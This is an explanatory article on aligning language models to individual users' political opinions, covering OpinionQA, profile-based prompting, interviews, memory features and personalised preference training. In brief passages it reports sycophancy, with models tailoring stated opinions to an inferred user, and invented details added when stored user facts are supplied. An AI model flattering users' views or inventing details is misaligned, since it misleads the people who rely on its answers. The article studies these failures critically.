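# Aligning language models to the opinions of individual users

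## What it means to align a model to one person's opinions

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People ask assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about abortion, taxes and how to vote. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, many of whom look for political information there.

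Opinion alignment means making the opinions a model states or predicts match those of a given person or group. To align a model to one person, a developer can give it a user profile, which contains information such as the person's age, ideology, past survey answers or a summary of earlier conversations. Some products fill in the profile automatically from a memory feature, which stores facts from a user's conversations and supplies them to the model later. The developer can also train the model to answer different users differently. Much of the research relies on OpinionQA, a collection of poll questions and answers that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to compare models with the American public.

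### How a model comes to state an opinion

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large collections of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda explains that, given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

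Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A few thousand pairs of requests and good responses can be enough to teach the model to answer questions. Preference training comes next. The model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, human annotators rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers as the annotators would. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation takes less computation and uses similar comparisons without a separate reward model.

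The annotators work partly from written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to be even-handed on politics and to avoid volunteering political opinions. The prompt comes last. It is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far and usually some standing instructions from the developer. Unlike fine-tuning and preference training, a prompt changes the model's input without changing the numbers inside the model.

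A model can pick up opinions at any of these points. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models. Most documents had no political slant, but left-leaning ones were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the data correlated strongly with the stance of the models (r = 0.88), and the correlation was already present in most of the base models. However, the comparison covers only eight issues, and the correlation does not show that the data caused the models' opinions.

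In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment using survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models of seven to eight billion parameters on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all of one group's to all of the other's. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance in the mixture, so a 70–30 split in the training examples produced a wider split in their answers. The models also favored the same group, though less strongly, on questions that the training examples had not covered. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration, but they still favored that group.

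In all of this research, an "opinion" is a position that a model's output expresses. Calling it a "belief" would also imply that something stable inside the model underlies the statement and shows up elsewhere. Santurkar and colleagues avoid that claim and treat a model's opinions as reflections of the people who helped make it.

Experiments on role-play support their caution. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model represented a statement as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning a large Llama model on a character's answers raised the score of false beliefs from that character's era by only 0.05. When challenged, the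 model defended such claims 14 per cent of the time. Prompting also changed what the model said, with little change in its internal representations. A deeper kind of character training raised the score by 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62 per cent, so the gap between what a model says and what it represents as true depends on how the developer induces the character.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), however, found evidence on the other side in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well across all the framings. But every case in that experiment had a right answer. Neither experiment tested opinions such as whether a rent cap is fair, which have no right answer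 in the same sense. It seems safest to describe what models state and leave open whether they believe it.

### OpinionQA and its measure

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the questions. For each question, they took the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, excluded refusals, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They could then compare this distribution of the model's opinions with the distribution of answers from a group of people.

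To compare two distributions they used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. Averaged over a set of questions *Q*, the alignment of distributions *D*₁ and *D*₂ is

$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1} \right)$$

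where *WD* is the distance and *N* is the number of answer options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the neighbouring option, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would treat the two models as equally wrong.

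None of the nine models matched the opinions of the American public well. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change.

The researchers then tested steerability, which is how far a model's stated opinions move towards a group's when the prompt asks for that group's view. On 500 contentious questions, they described one of 22 groups to the model in three ways and kept the description that worked best for each question. Most models improved only modestly, even with this generous scoring. The groups that a model matched poorly before steering still trailed the others afterwards.

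These results are dated, since the models are from 2022 or earlier, but one finding remains more relevant than the rest. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback, and it often put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. Its alignment was 0.71 with very liberal respondents and 0.66 with very conservative ones, while the older base model davinci scored about 0.77 with both. So the newer model leaned left, but it also fitted everybody worse, because people within real groups disagree and its answers hardly varied.

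Newer models show the same loss of spread. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their fine-tuned counterparts on 59 Pew questions about economics. When the models answered one at a time as members of a group, the base models came closer to the real spread of opinion. When the models were asked what percentage of the group would choose each option, the fine-tuned models generally did better. In the largest pair, the base model's average error was 0.44 when answering as group members and 0.46 when estimating percentages, while the fine-tuned model's was 0.64 and 0.35. A model can apparently have fairly good information about what people think and still imitate them poorly.

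### Default opinions in current models

Default opinions are those a model states when its prompt contains nothing about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) applied the same distance measure to 1,540 Pew questions and six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of all questions and on 75 to 82 per cent of the most partisan ones.

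The models' apparent leftward lean changes with how they are tested, which suggests that their default answers already reflect an assumption about who the user is. When told to choose the answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, although the prompt gave no hint of the user's politics. One sentence presenting the user as a conservative Republican brought all six models closer to Republicans on most of the 500 most partisan questions.

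The political views a model expresses also depend on the form of the question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with parties of the left. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and asked for a vote. The eight that answered agreed most, on the whole, with parties of the centre and centre-right. Some of those referenda date from 2021, so the results may have been in the models' training data, and GPT-5.4 sided with the winning camp 98 per cent of the time. Still, a questionnaire score seems to be a poor predictor of how a model will vote on an actual ballot measure.

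Some assistants give no opinion. In Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems, Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion with any user, while OpenAI's GPT took one with users of every political identity.

### A group's opinions and a person's

OpinionQA compares models with groups, but people in the same demographic group can hold different opinions. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) showed this using individual answers from the same polls. They paired respondents with identical demographics and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pairs clustered at around 0.4 to 0.5. For example, two Asian women, both political independents, disagreed about gun owners with children at home. One thought it essential that they keep all their guns unloaded, and the other thought it important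 but not essential. A model prompted with only the traits the women share could predict both answers only by luck. Adding a person's own past answers to the prompt improved the predictions.

A model that matches a group's opinions more closely can match its individual members less often. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's renters favour a ballot measure to cap rent increases, and two models answer for a randomly chosen renter without any information about that person. The first says yes 60 per cent of the time. It matches the renters perfectly as a group and scores 1 on the OpinionQA measure, but it gives the renter's own answer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second always says yes. It gives the renter's own answer 60 per cent of the time, but its group score is only 0.6.

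### Predicting, writing and answering

Suppose the invented measure is called Measure R, and one of the renters, Dana, uses an assistant whose profile of her includes a dozen survey answers in favour of tenants' rights. If she asks it, "How do you think I would vote on Measure R?", she is asking for a prediction. The prediction is right if it matches how Dana says she would vote, whether or not the measure is a good one.

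Dana might instead ask for a letter to the local paper supporting the measure. Readers will take the letter as her opinion, so the assistant can argue her side without giving landlords equal space, though it should not invent facts. For this, the assistant needs to know her reasons as well as how she would vote. A tenant afraid of eviction and an economist worried about landlords' market power could vote the same way and write very different letters.

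Then Dana asks, "Would Measure R make it easier to find a flat here?" An assistant that answers in line with her views says yes, because her profile suggests that she thinks so. But a prediction of her opinion isn't evidence of how many flats will be empty next year. Even a model that correctly predicted her answer to every housing question could only tell her what she already thinks, and she may have asked because she doubted it.

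"Should I vote for it?" is harder to answer because her values properly bear on the answer. If she cares more about current tenants keeping their homes than about newcomers finding one, the assistant serves her better by weighing the likely effects according to that priority. It still has to work out what those effects would be, and predicting survey answers accurately doesn't mean it knows them.

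Researchers tend to treat these tasks as one. Hwang and colleagues write about aligning a model to a user, but they measured how often it correctly predicted the user's survey answers. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes OpinionQA as popular both for simulating people and for aligning models with people's differing preferences, two purposes that require different evidence of success. Santurkar and colleagues, who created OpinionQA, had warned developers against treating it as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately.

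Much of the dispute over tailoring concerns the effect of answers like the one about the flats when they are repeated across many conversations and users. An assistant that keeps answering from within Dana's outlook could entrench her beliefs, making them more extreme, more certain or harder to revise. A common model that gives everyone the same default opinions could instead cause homogenisation, in which people's views become more alike. Tailoring for everyone could cause fragmentation, in which Dana and her neighbours have less information and fewer arguments in common when they vote.

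## What a user profile contains and how a prompt uses it

The simplest way to give an assistant a profile of Dana is to write it into the prompt. The same model can then answer for her in one conversation and for her landlord in the next. What the profile should contain is less obvious. Hwang and colleagues compared three kinds of information: demographic traits, ideology and the person's past answers.

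### A profile made of survey answers

The researchers sampled 100 respondents for each of OpinionQA's 15 topics. They put a fifth of each respondent's answers, up to 16, in the profile and had text-davinci-003 predict the rest. They gave the model no training for the task and no worked examples.

The demographic part covered region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income. The ideological part gave the person's party and political outlook, and the sample prompts also listed religion and attendance at services. Past answers appeared as short statements, such as "I attend gun shows sometimes."

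One sample prompt describes a conservative Republican who is Roman Catholic, aged 30 to 49, and earns between $75,000 and $100,000. It then gives a numbered list of the person's opinions on guns, including that sport shooting is the main reason for owning one. The prompt ends with a new survey question about how important it is for gun owners without children at home to take safety courses, and the model has to pick the option this person would choose. This is the same kind of request as Dana's "How do you think I would vote on Measure R?"

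Some of a person's 16 answers may have no bearing on the new question, so the researchers also tried including only the three, five or eight most relevant ones. To find them, they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

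$$\text{sim}(q, o) = \frac{q \cdot o}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert o \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the new question and *o* is the embedding of a past opinion. A score near 1 means that the two arrows point in nearly the same direction. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question about safety courses has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a statement about gun shows has (0.8, 0.3) and a statement about health worries has (0.1, 0.9). The gun-show statement scores 0.97 and the health statement 0.22. Software computes this score for every past opinion and copies the few with the highest scores into the prompt.

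The method always returns the number of answers requested, even if few of them are close to the question. For example, one sample prompt lists eight opinions under the heading of guns, and the fourth is a mild worry about having a personal health crisis.

### What past answers add

Hwang and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. An exact match means that the model chose the same option as the person. A collapsed match merges neighbouring options, so "very likely" and "somewhat likely" count as the same answer.

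| Information about the person in the prompt | Exact match | Collapsed match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Three most relevant past answers | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Eight most relevant past answers | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Demographics, ideology and all past answers | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most relevant past answers | 0.54 | 0.70 |

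A prompt containing only eight of a user's past answers scored five points higher than one containing only demographics and ideology. Adding demographics and ideology to the eight answers raised the score by only two more points. Three relevant answers alone produced as many exact matches as the full set of answers combined with demographics and ideology, but selecting the best eight made almost no difference to collapsed matches (0.69 against 0.70). Apparently, the full set was enough for the model to predict which side of a question the user would take, and the relevant answers helped it predict how strongly the user felt.

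Even with the best profile, the model chose the wrong option nearly half the time. The test favoured the model because the past answers came from the same poll as the questions, so it used a person's views on guns to predict their other views on guns. Predicting Dana's views on immigration from her views on housing is harder.

Results also varied widely by topic. On guns, adding past answers to demographics and ideology raised exact matches from 0.51 to 0.63. On gender and leadership, demographics and ideology alone made the model less accurate than no profile (0.45 against 0.50), but adding past answers raised accuracy to 0.59. On political views, adding them raised accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.52, and on automation accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.48. These last two results are best read as no change, because the margin of error was about one point in either direction for the full set and is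 nearer four points for a single topic, which has roughly a fifteenth of the data.

The result for political views may have arisen because the profile already included the person's party and ideology, which probably convey much of what another political answer would. For automation, Hwang and colleagues suggest that past answers at odds with a person's demographics may have confused the model.

They describe that kind of confusion as one of the most common errors and give an example. A Black Democrat was asked whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described them well. Given only the person's demographics and ideology, the model correctly predicted that it did. The researchers then added a past answer in which the person had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well, and the model wrongly switched its prediction to "does not describe me well".

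The two questions have nearly the same wording, so their embeddings would be similar. But similar wording doesn't make one answer good evidence for the other. A human reader might have made the same mistake, since people who support one cause often support the other, and no information available to the model showed that this person was an exception.

### Do like-minded people share an ideology?

Hwang and colleagues gave another argument for using past answers. They compared pairs of respondents who had more than ten questions in common and called a pair similar if 70 per cent of their answers matched. Around 80 per cent of the similar pairs had different ideologies, which seems like strong evidence that ideology is a weak predictor of opinion.

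Taken alone, the 80 per cent figure is very weak evidence, because most pairs of people have different ideologies anyway. In the paper's appendix, only about 16 per cent of all pairs share an ideology. If ideology were unrelated to opinion, about 84 per cent of the similar pairs would still differ in ideology, which is close to the reported figure.

What we want to know is how much more likely two people are to think alike if they share an ideology. Bayes' rule gives the answer from the published percentages. On guns, 45 per cent of all pairs had similar opinions, 19 per cent of those similar pairs shared an ideology, and 16 per cent of all pairs did. Writing *S* for similar opinions and *I* for a shared ideology:

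$$P(S \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(I)} = \frac{0.19 \times 0.45}{0.16} \approx 0.53$$

The appendix reports the same quantity directly, as 52.67 per cent. For pairs with different ideologies, the calculation is 0.81 × 0.45 / 0.84, or about 43 per cent. Sharing an ideology therefore raises the chance of having similar opinions on guns modestly, from 43 to 53 per cent.

On political views, the same calculation gives about 38 per cent for pairs who share an ideology and 12 per cent for pairs who do not, so ideology matters a great deal here. This fits the prediction results, in which past answers helped a lot on guns and hardly at all on political views. Automation is an exception, because past answers did not help there even though ideology made little difference (15 per cent against 13).

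Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people with similar ideologies are more likely to hold similar opinions. Their case for using past answers still holds because it rests on the accuracy figures. But the 80 per cent figure is not evidence that ideology is uninformative.

### Choosing the evidence

The Black Lives Matter error suggests that the details in a profile need to be selected more carefully. Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection*, first measured how much harm irrelevant details do. For each of 197 questions about guns, two annotators and ChatGPT marked which of 12 demographic and ideological attributes were relevant. Adding one irrelevant attribute to the relevant ones changed about 30 per cent of ChatGPT's predictions.

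Accuracy fell only from 37.6 to 35.5 per cent, or about four questions out of 197, so most of the changed predictions were no worse on balance than the ones they replaced. The changes are still a problem for a user, because if mentioning Dana's citizenship can flip the model's guess about her view of gun laws, the guess depends on which facts her profile happens to include.

Their remedy, which they first circulated as ChOiRe and later renamed Chain-of-Opinion, has four steps:

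1. A language model reads the new question and discards the demographic and ideological attributes that seem irrelevant. ChatGPT kept fewer than five of the 12 on average.
2. The model ranks the person's past answers by how useful they are for predicting the new one, instead of by similarity of meaning, and keeps the top few.
3. It goes through the remaining attributes to infer the person's values, then through the past answers to infer their beliefs and norms, and only then predicts an answer.
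4. It repeats the prediction with 8, 10 and 12 past answers and takes the most frequent result.

In one example about guns, a past answer on how common guns were in the community where the person grew up ranked highly for similarity but gave little help with the question. The similarity method left out a far more informative answer about gun safety measures.

They tested the method on 5,603 questions from 375 OpinionQA respondents. ChatGPT scored 50.2 per cent with Hwang and colleagues' prompt and 52.7 per cent with the four steps, while GPT-4 went from 58.0 to 59.4 per cent. The improvement of "up to 4%" reported in the abstract is relative, and corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points over the best rival method. Switching from ChatGPT to GPT-4 with Hwang and colleagues' prompt raised the score by nearly eight points, far more than selecting evidence better did.

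The ranking step produced a particularly small gain. Ranking past answers by usefulness, as judged by ChatGPT, instead of by similarity raised accuracy by less than a point, even though the two rankings had almost no correlation. One likely reason is that each person had only about 20 past answers, so two very different rankings could still share several of their top eight. Selection may matter more when an assistant has hundreds of past conversations to search, but this experiment didn't test that.

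Do and colleagues also removed parts of the profile. With the full method, ChatGPT scored 51.7 per cent without demographics and ideology and 50.1 per cent without past answers, so past answers were again more valuable. With the plain prompt, demographics and ideology alone barely raised the score, from 46.6 per cent with no profile to 47.2 per cent.

### Two-hour interviews

A survey answer shows what a person chose but not why. The prompt template in *PrimeX* (2025), a dataset of people's opinions and explanations, has space after each past answer for the person's written reason. An assistant drafting Dana's letter to the newspaper would need those reasons. Interviews provide much more information, because people can explain their reasons at length and raise topics that questionnaires don't cover.

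Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An AI voice interviewer generated follow-up questions as it worked through an existing script, which began with the person's life story and then covered subjects such as work, neighbourhood, encounters with the police and political views. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later.

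The researchers put each person's information into a prompt and had a model predict that person's answers to 150 questions. They first used GPT-4o, then reran everything with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, for a revised version of the paper.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| A short paragraph by the participant | 59.7 |
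| The person's other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

A very capable model given a person's demographics did barely better than a rule that predicts the most common answer for everyone. It did no better with the self-written paragraph, a discouraging result for assistants that rely on a few lines users write about themselves. In a further test on 200 participants, predictions made from demographics matched the real person 61 per cent of the time, but matched the model's generic predictions, made for someone it knew nothing about, 75 per cent of the time. Predictions made from interviews and survey answers together matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic predictions 64 per cent of the time.

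*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats the more impressive number that an earlier version of the study became known for, describing the simulated people as 85 per cent as accurate as participants repeating their own answers. This is normalised accuracy, which divides the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeat their own answers. Always predicting the most common answer would score about 75 per cent on the same measure.

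The interviews also contained less information about opinions than their length suggests. The researchers had Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and judge whether each one stated or implied the answer to each question. For factual questions, such as whether the person has a job, it found that 70 per cent of the answers were stated or implied. For political attitudes and votes, the figure was 26 per cent, and only 2 per cent of the answers were stated outright. The model often had to reason from broad statements. For example, it inferred one participant's view of the death penalty from her description of herself as very liberal.

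Interviews predicted a person's background, work, religion and well-being better, while other survey answers predicted attitudes better. This difference matters for opinion alignment because the overall score of 69.4 per cent mixes opinions with facts such as marital status. Survey answers seem to be the better source for someone's political views, and they are much cheaper to collect than a two-hour interview.

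When the researchers deleted 80 per cent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent, which kept about three-quarters of the advantage over demographics. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7 per cent, so the benefit comes mostly from what people said and hardly at all from how they said it.

Comparing the two models helps in judging the older studies. Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o with every kind of profile, and the ranking of the profiles stayed the same. The advantage of the richest profile over demographics grew by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so a better profile is still useful with a better model. Part of the general improvement may come from steadier answers, since the two models were indistinguishable after correcting for how much their answers vary between runs.

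Participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. But the richer profiles predicted their choices no better than demographics did, or than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. A profile that captures Dana's stated views on fairness may therefore not predict how she acts when her own money is at stake.

The study as a whole warrants some caution because three of its authors founded a company that builds AI simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

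### Values written out in words

If a summary of an interview is nearly as useful as the interview itself, a few sentences might also replace a long list of answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values that seemed to explain them. A smaller model, trained for this task, read only the description and predicted the person's other ratings. The data included an OpinionQA poll and ratings of hate speech, toxic conversations and moral questions.

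They measured how much each kind of profile reduced the second model's uncertainty. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a model without any profile gives to the person's actual answer, and *p*ᵥ the probability given by a model with one. Over *n* answers, the usable information in the profile is

$$I = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log_2 p_v(y_i) - \log_2 p_0(y_i) \right]$$

where *yᵢ* is the person's actual answer to question *i*. If a profile of Dana raises the probability of her real answer from 0.4 to 0.8, that answer contributes one bit. The measure gives credit for being less unsure, even when the model's first guess stays the same.

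A person's raw past ratings generally held the most information, followed by written value profiles and then demographics. In the four larger datasets, the value profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the information in the raw ratings.

OpinionQA was the exception to this order, because demographics, which included political affiliation, gave the model more information than the value profiles did. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared a single value profile. On OpinionQA, eight shared profiles predicted people's answers about as well as a separate profile for each person, and two kept around half of the information. The two groups were mostly liberals and mostly conservatives, although the model that wrote the profiles had seen no demographic data. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' result for political views. On strongly partisan questions, a person's profile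 may contain little information beyond which side that person is on.

The case for value profiles, then, depends less on their accuracy than on people being able to read them. Suppose Dana's profile says she puts the security of current tenants above new building. If that is wrong, or was true only of one ballot measure, she can see the mistake and correct it. She couldn't do that with a list of embeddings. Changes to a profile also seem to affect predictions in an understandable way. Given two value profiles and two sets of predictions for an OpinionQA question, Gemini matched the profiles to the predictions correctly about 95 per cent of the time. But the study did not have real users edit their profiles, so we don't know whether people would bother or whether their corrections would improve the predictions.

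A written profile also adds guesswork, because several values can explain the same answers and the model that writes the profile has to pick one. Dana's support for tenants' rights might come from a belief in equality, distrust of large companies or fear of losing her flat. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest it may be better to let people state their own values, for instance in an interview.

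### How memory fills in a profile

Memory features build a profile from ordinary conversations, since most users will never complete a Pew survey or sit through a two-hour interview. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) describes current assistants as using the stored facts when they seem relevant, for example by retrieving them at the model's request.

A product can keep a short summary of the user and add it to every prompt, or it can search earlier conversations for passages related to the new question and add only those, much as Hwang and colleagues retrieved past survey answers. A summary is always available, but it leaves out whatever seemed unimportant when it was written. Retrieval preserves the user's own words, but it can bring back a passage that resembles the question without helping to answer it.

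Hwang and colleagues had already proposed a growing memory of the user's opinions, in which the system would start with demographics and rely more on the person's own views as it collected them. Their accuracy figures support that order, but the figures come from clean survey answers, and a chat history is much messier. If Dana asks how to contest an eviction notice, a memory feature might reasonably store that she rents her flat, although she might be asking for a friend. Storing that she supports rent control would be a guess.

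None of the prediction experiments above used profiles from ordinary chats. The interviews are the closest comparison, and they revealed people's circumstances far more often than their political attitudes. A memory built from chats probably has the same imbalance, perhaps a larger one, since nobody asks the user to describe their politics.

A partial profile can also make a model overconfident. Litvak and Liu asked five models for advice on behalf of ten invented people, with and without stored facts about them. A model rated the advice as more useful and better suited to the person when the facts were included, but the share of answers containing invented details rose from at most 1 per cent to between 3.7 and 11.7 per cent. The researchers then organised the facts under headings such as health, past history and family roles, and marked anything missing as unknown. The share with invented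 details fell to between 1.7 and 4.0 per cent, and the models mentioned more of the gaps in their information. The tests covered advice to invented people rather than the opinions of real ones, but the idea could carry over to opinions. Dana's profile could record that she favours tenants' rights and mark her view of new building as unknown, which would give the assistant a reason to ask her about it.

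## Training a model to answer differently for different users

Besides giving a model a profile of Dana to read, a developer can train it to respond to differences between users. Ordinary preference training works against this because it combines everyone's choices into one score and trains the model to favour the highest-scoring answers.

### How one score erases disagreement

Suppose an assistant's users compare two answers to a question about Measure R. Answer A starts from the security of current tenants, and answer B starts from the supply of new flats. Sixty per cent of users prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B.

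Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The best fit here is a probability of 0.6, so the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

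The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model, *D*_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first one's probabilities have moved from the second one's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e* to the power of *r*/β and rescales. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds become

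$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(x,A) - r(x,B))/\beta} = 1 \times e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 58$$

Odds of 58 to 1 mean that the model gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time. The training goal doesn't reward it for reproducing the users' 60–40 split. Answer A scores higher, so the model gives it as often as the penalty allows. If β were 0.5, the model would give A 69 per cent of the time, and it would match the users only if β were exactly 1.

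Direct preference optimisation has the same solution, so it also ends at 98 per cent. A variant called IPO uses a fixed target gap for every comparison, so opposing votes offset each other, and the same example gives about 73 per cent. Real training covers many prompts at once and rarely reaches the exact optimum, so these figures are idealised. The calculation may still help to explain why text-davinci-003's answers to OpinionQA hardly varied.

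Adjusting the penalty wouldn't solve the problem for individuals. Dana prefers answer A, and her landlord prefers answer B. A model that gives A 98 per cent of the time almost never gives the landlord the answer he prefers. A model that perfectly matched the overall split in users' preferences would give both of them B 40 per cent of the time.

Choices between answers also leave out how much people care. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a majority's mild preference outweighed serious harm to a minority. In the paper's simulations, some users wanted a robot to go to one place and others wanted it to go to another. Training on the pooled choices averaged the two goals, so the robot went to a place that neither group wanted.

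### Inferring what kind of user is asking

Poddar and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model a second input, a short list of numbers *z* that stands for whatever makes one user's choices differ from another's. Nobody labels *z* or decides in advance what its numbers mean. Variational preference learning estimates it from the user's choices:

1. The user chooses between pairs of answers to a handful of questions. The researchers have two to eight questions in mind.
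2. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, and a second network, the encoder, combines the embeddings into an estimate of *z* with a margin of uncertainty.
3. The reward model scores a new answer using both the answer's embedding and *z*, so the same answer can score high for Dana and low for her landlord.

The developer trains the encoder and the reward model together. For a user whose choices are *C*, training maximises

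$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log P(A \succ B \mid x, z)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C) \parallel p(z)\big)$$

Here *q* is the encoder's estimate and *p* is a starting guess that is the same for every user. The first term rewards correct predictions of this user's choices. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the estimate near the starting guess unless the choices justify moving it. This is sensible when a user has answered only two questions.

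*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two ways a personalised score can change the assistant's answers. The developer can use the score to train the language model. Alternatively, the model can write several answers to Dana's question and send her the one that scores highest for her. This second method needs no further training but takes more computation for every reply.

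Because *z* comes with a margin of uncertainty, the system can also pick the questions that would reduce that uncertainty most. In the robot simulations, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions. An assistant might choose what to ask Dana in the same way.

The language tests used simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on their favourite and least favourite pets but disagreed about those in between. In another, some users always preferred the answer GPT-4 rated more helpful, and others always preferred the one it rated more honest. A harder version added users who valued truthfulness or instruction-following.

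The hidden variable helped a great deal in these tests, but much less in a replication with newer models. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the reward model often made no use of *z*. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Study and model | Types of simulated user | One pooled score | Hidden variable | With Kim and Kim's changes |
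|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8 | 74.8 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5 | 61.5 | – |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

In Kim and Kim's runs with four types of user, the encoder gave practically the same *z* for everyone at every penalty weight they tried. The formula makes this easy because a reward model that already receives the full prompt and answer can predict many choices without knowing the user, and an encoder that always returns the starting guess incurs no penalty. The personalised system then becomes an ordinary pooled one, which a developer would notice only by checking.

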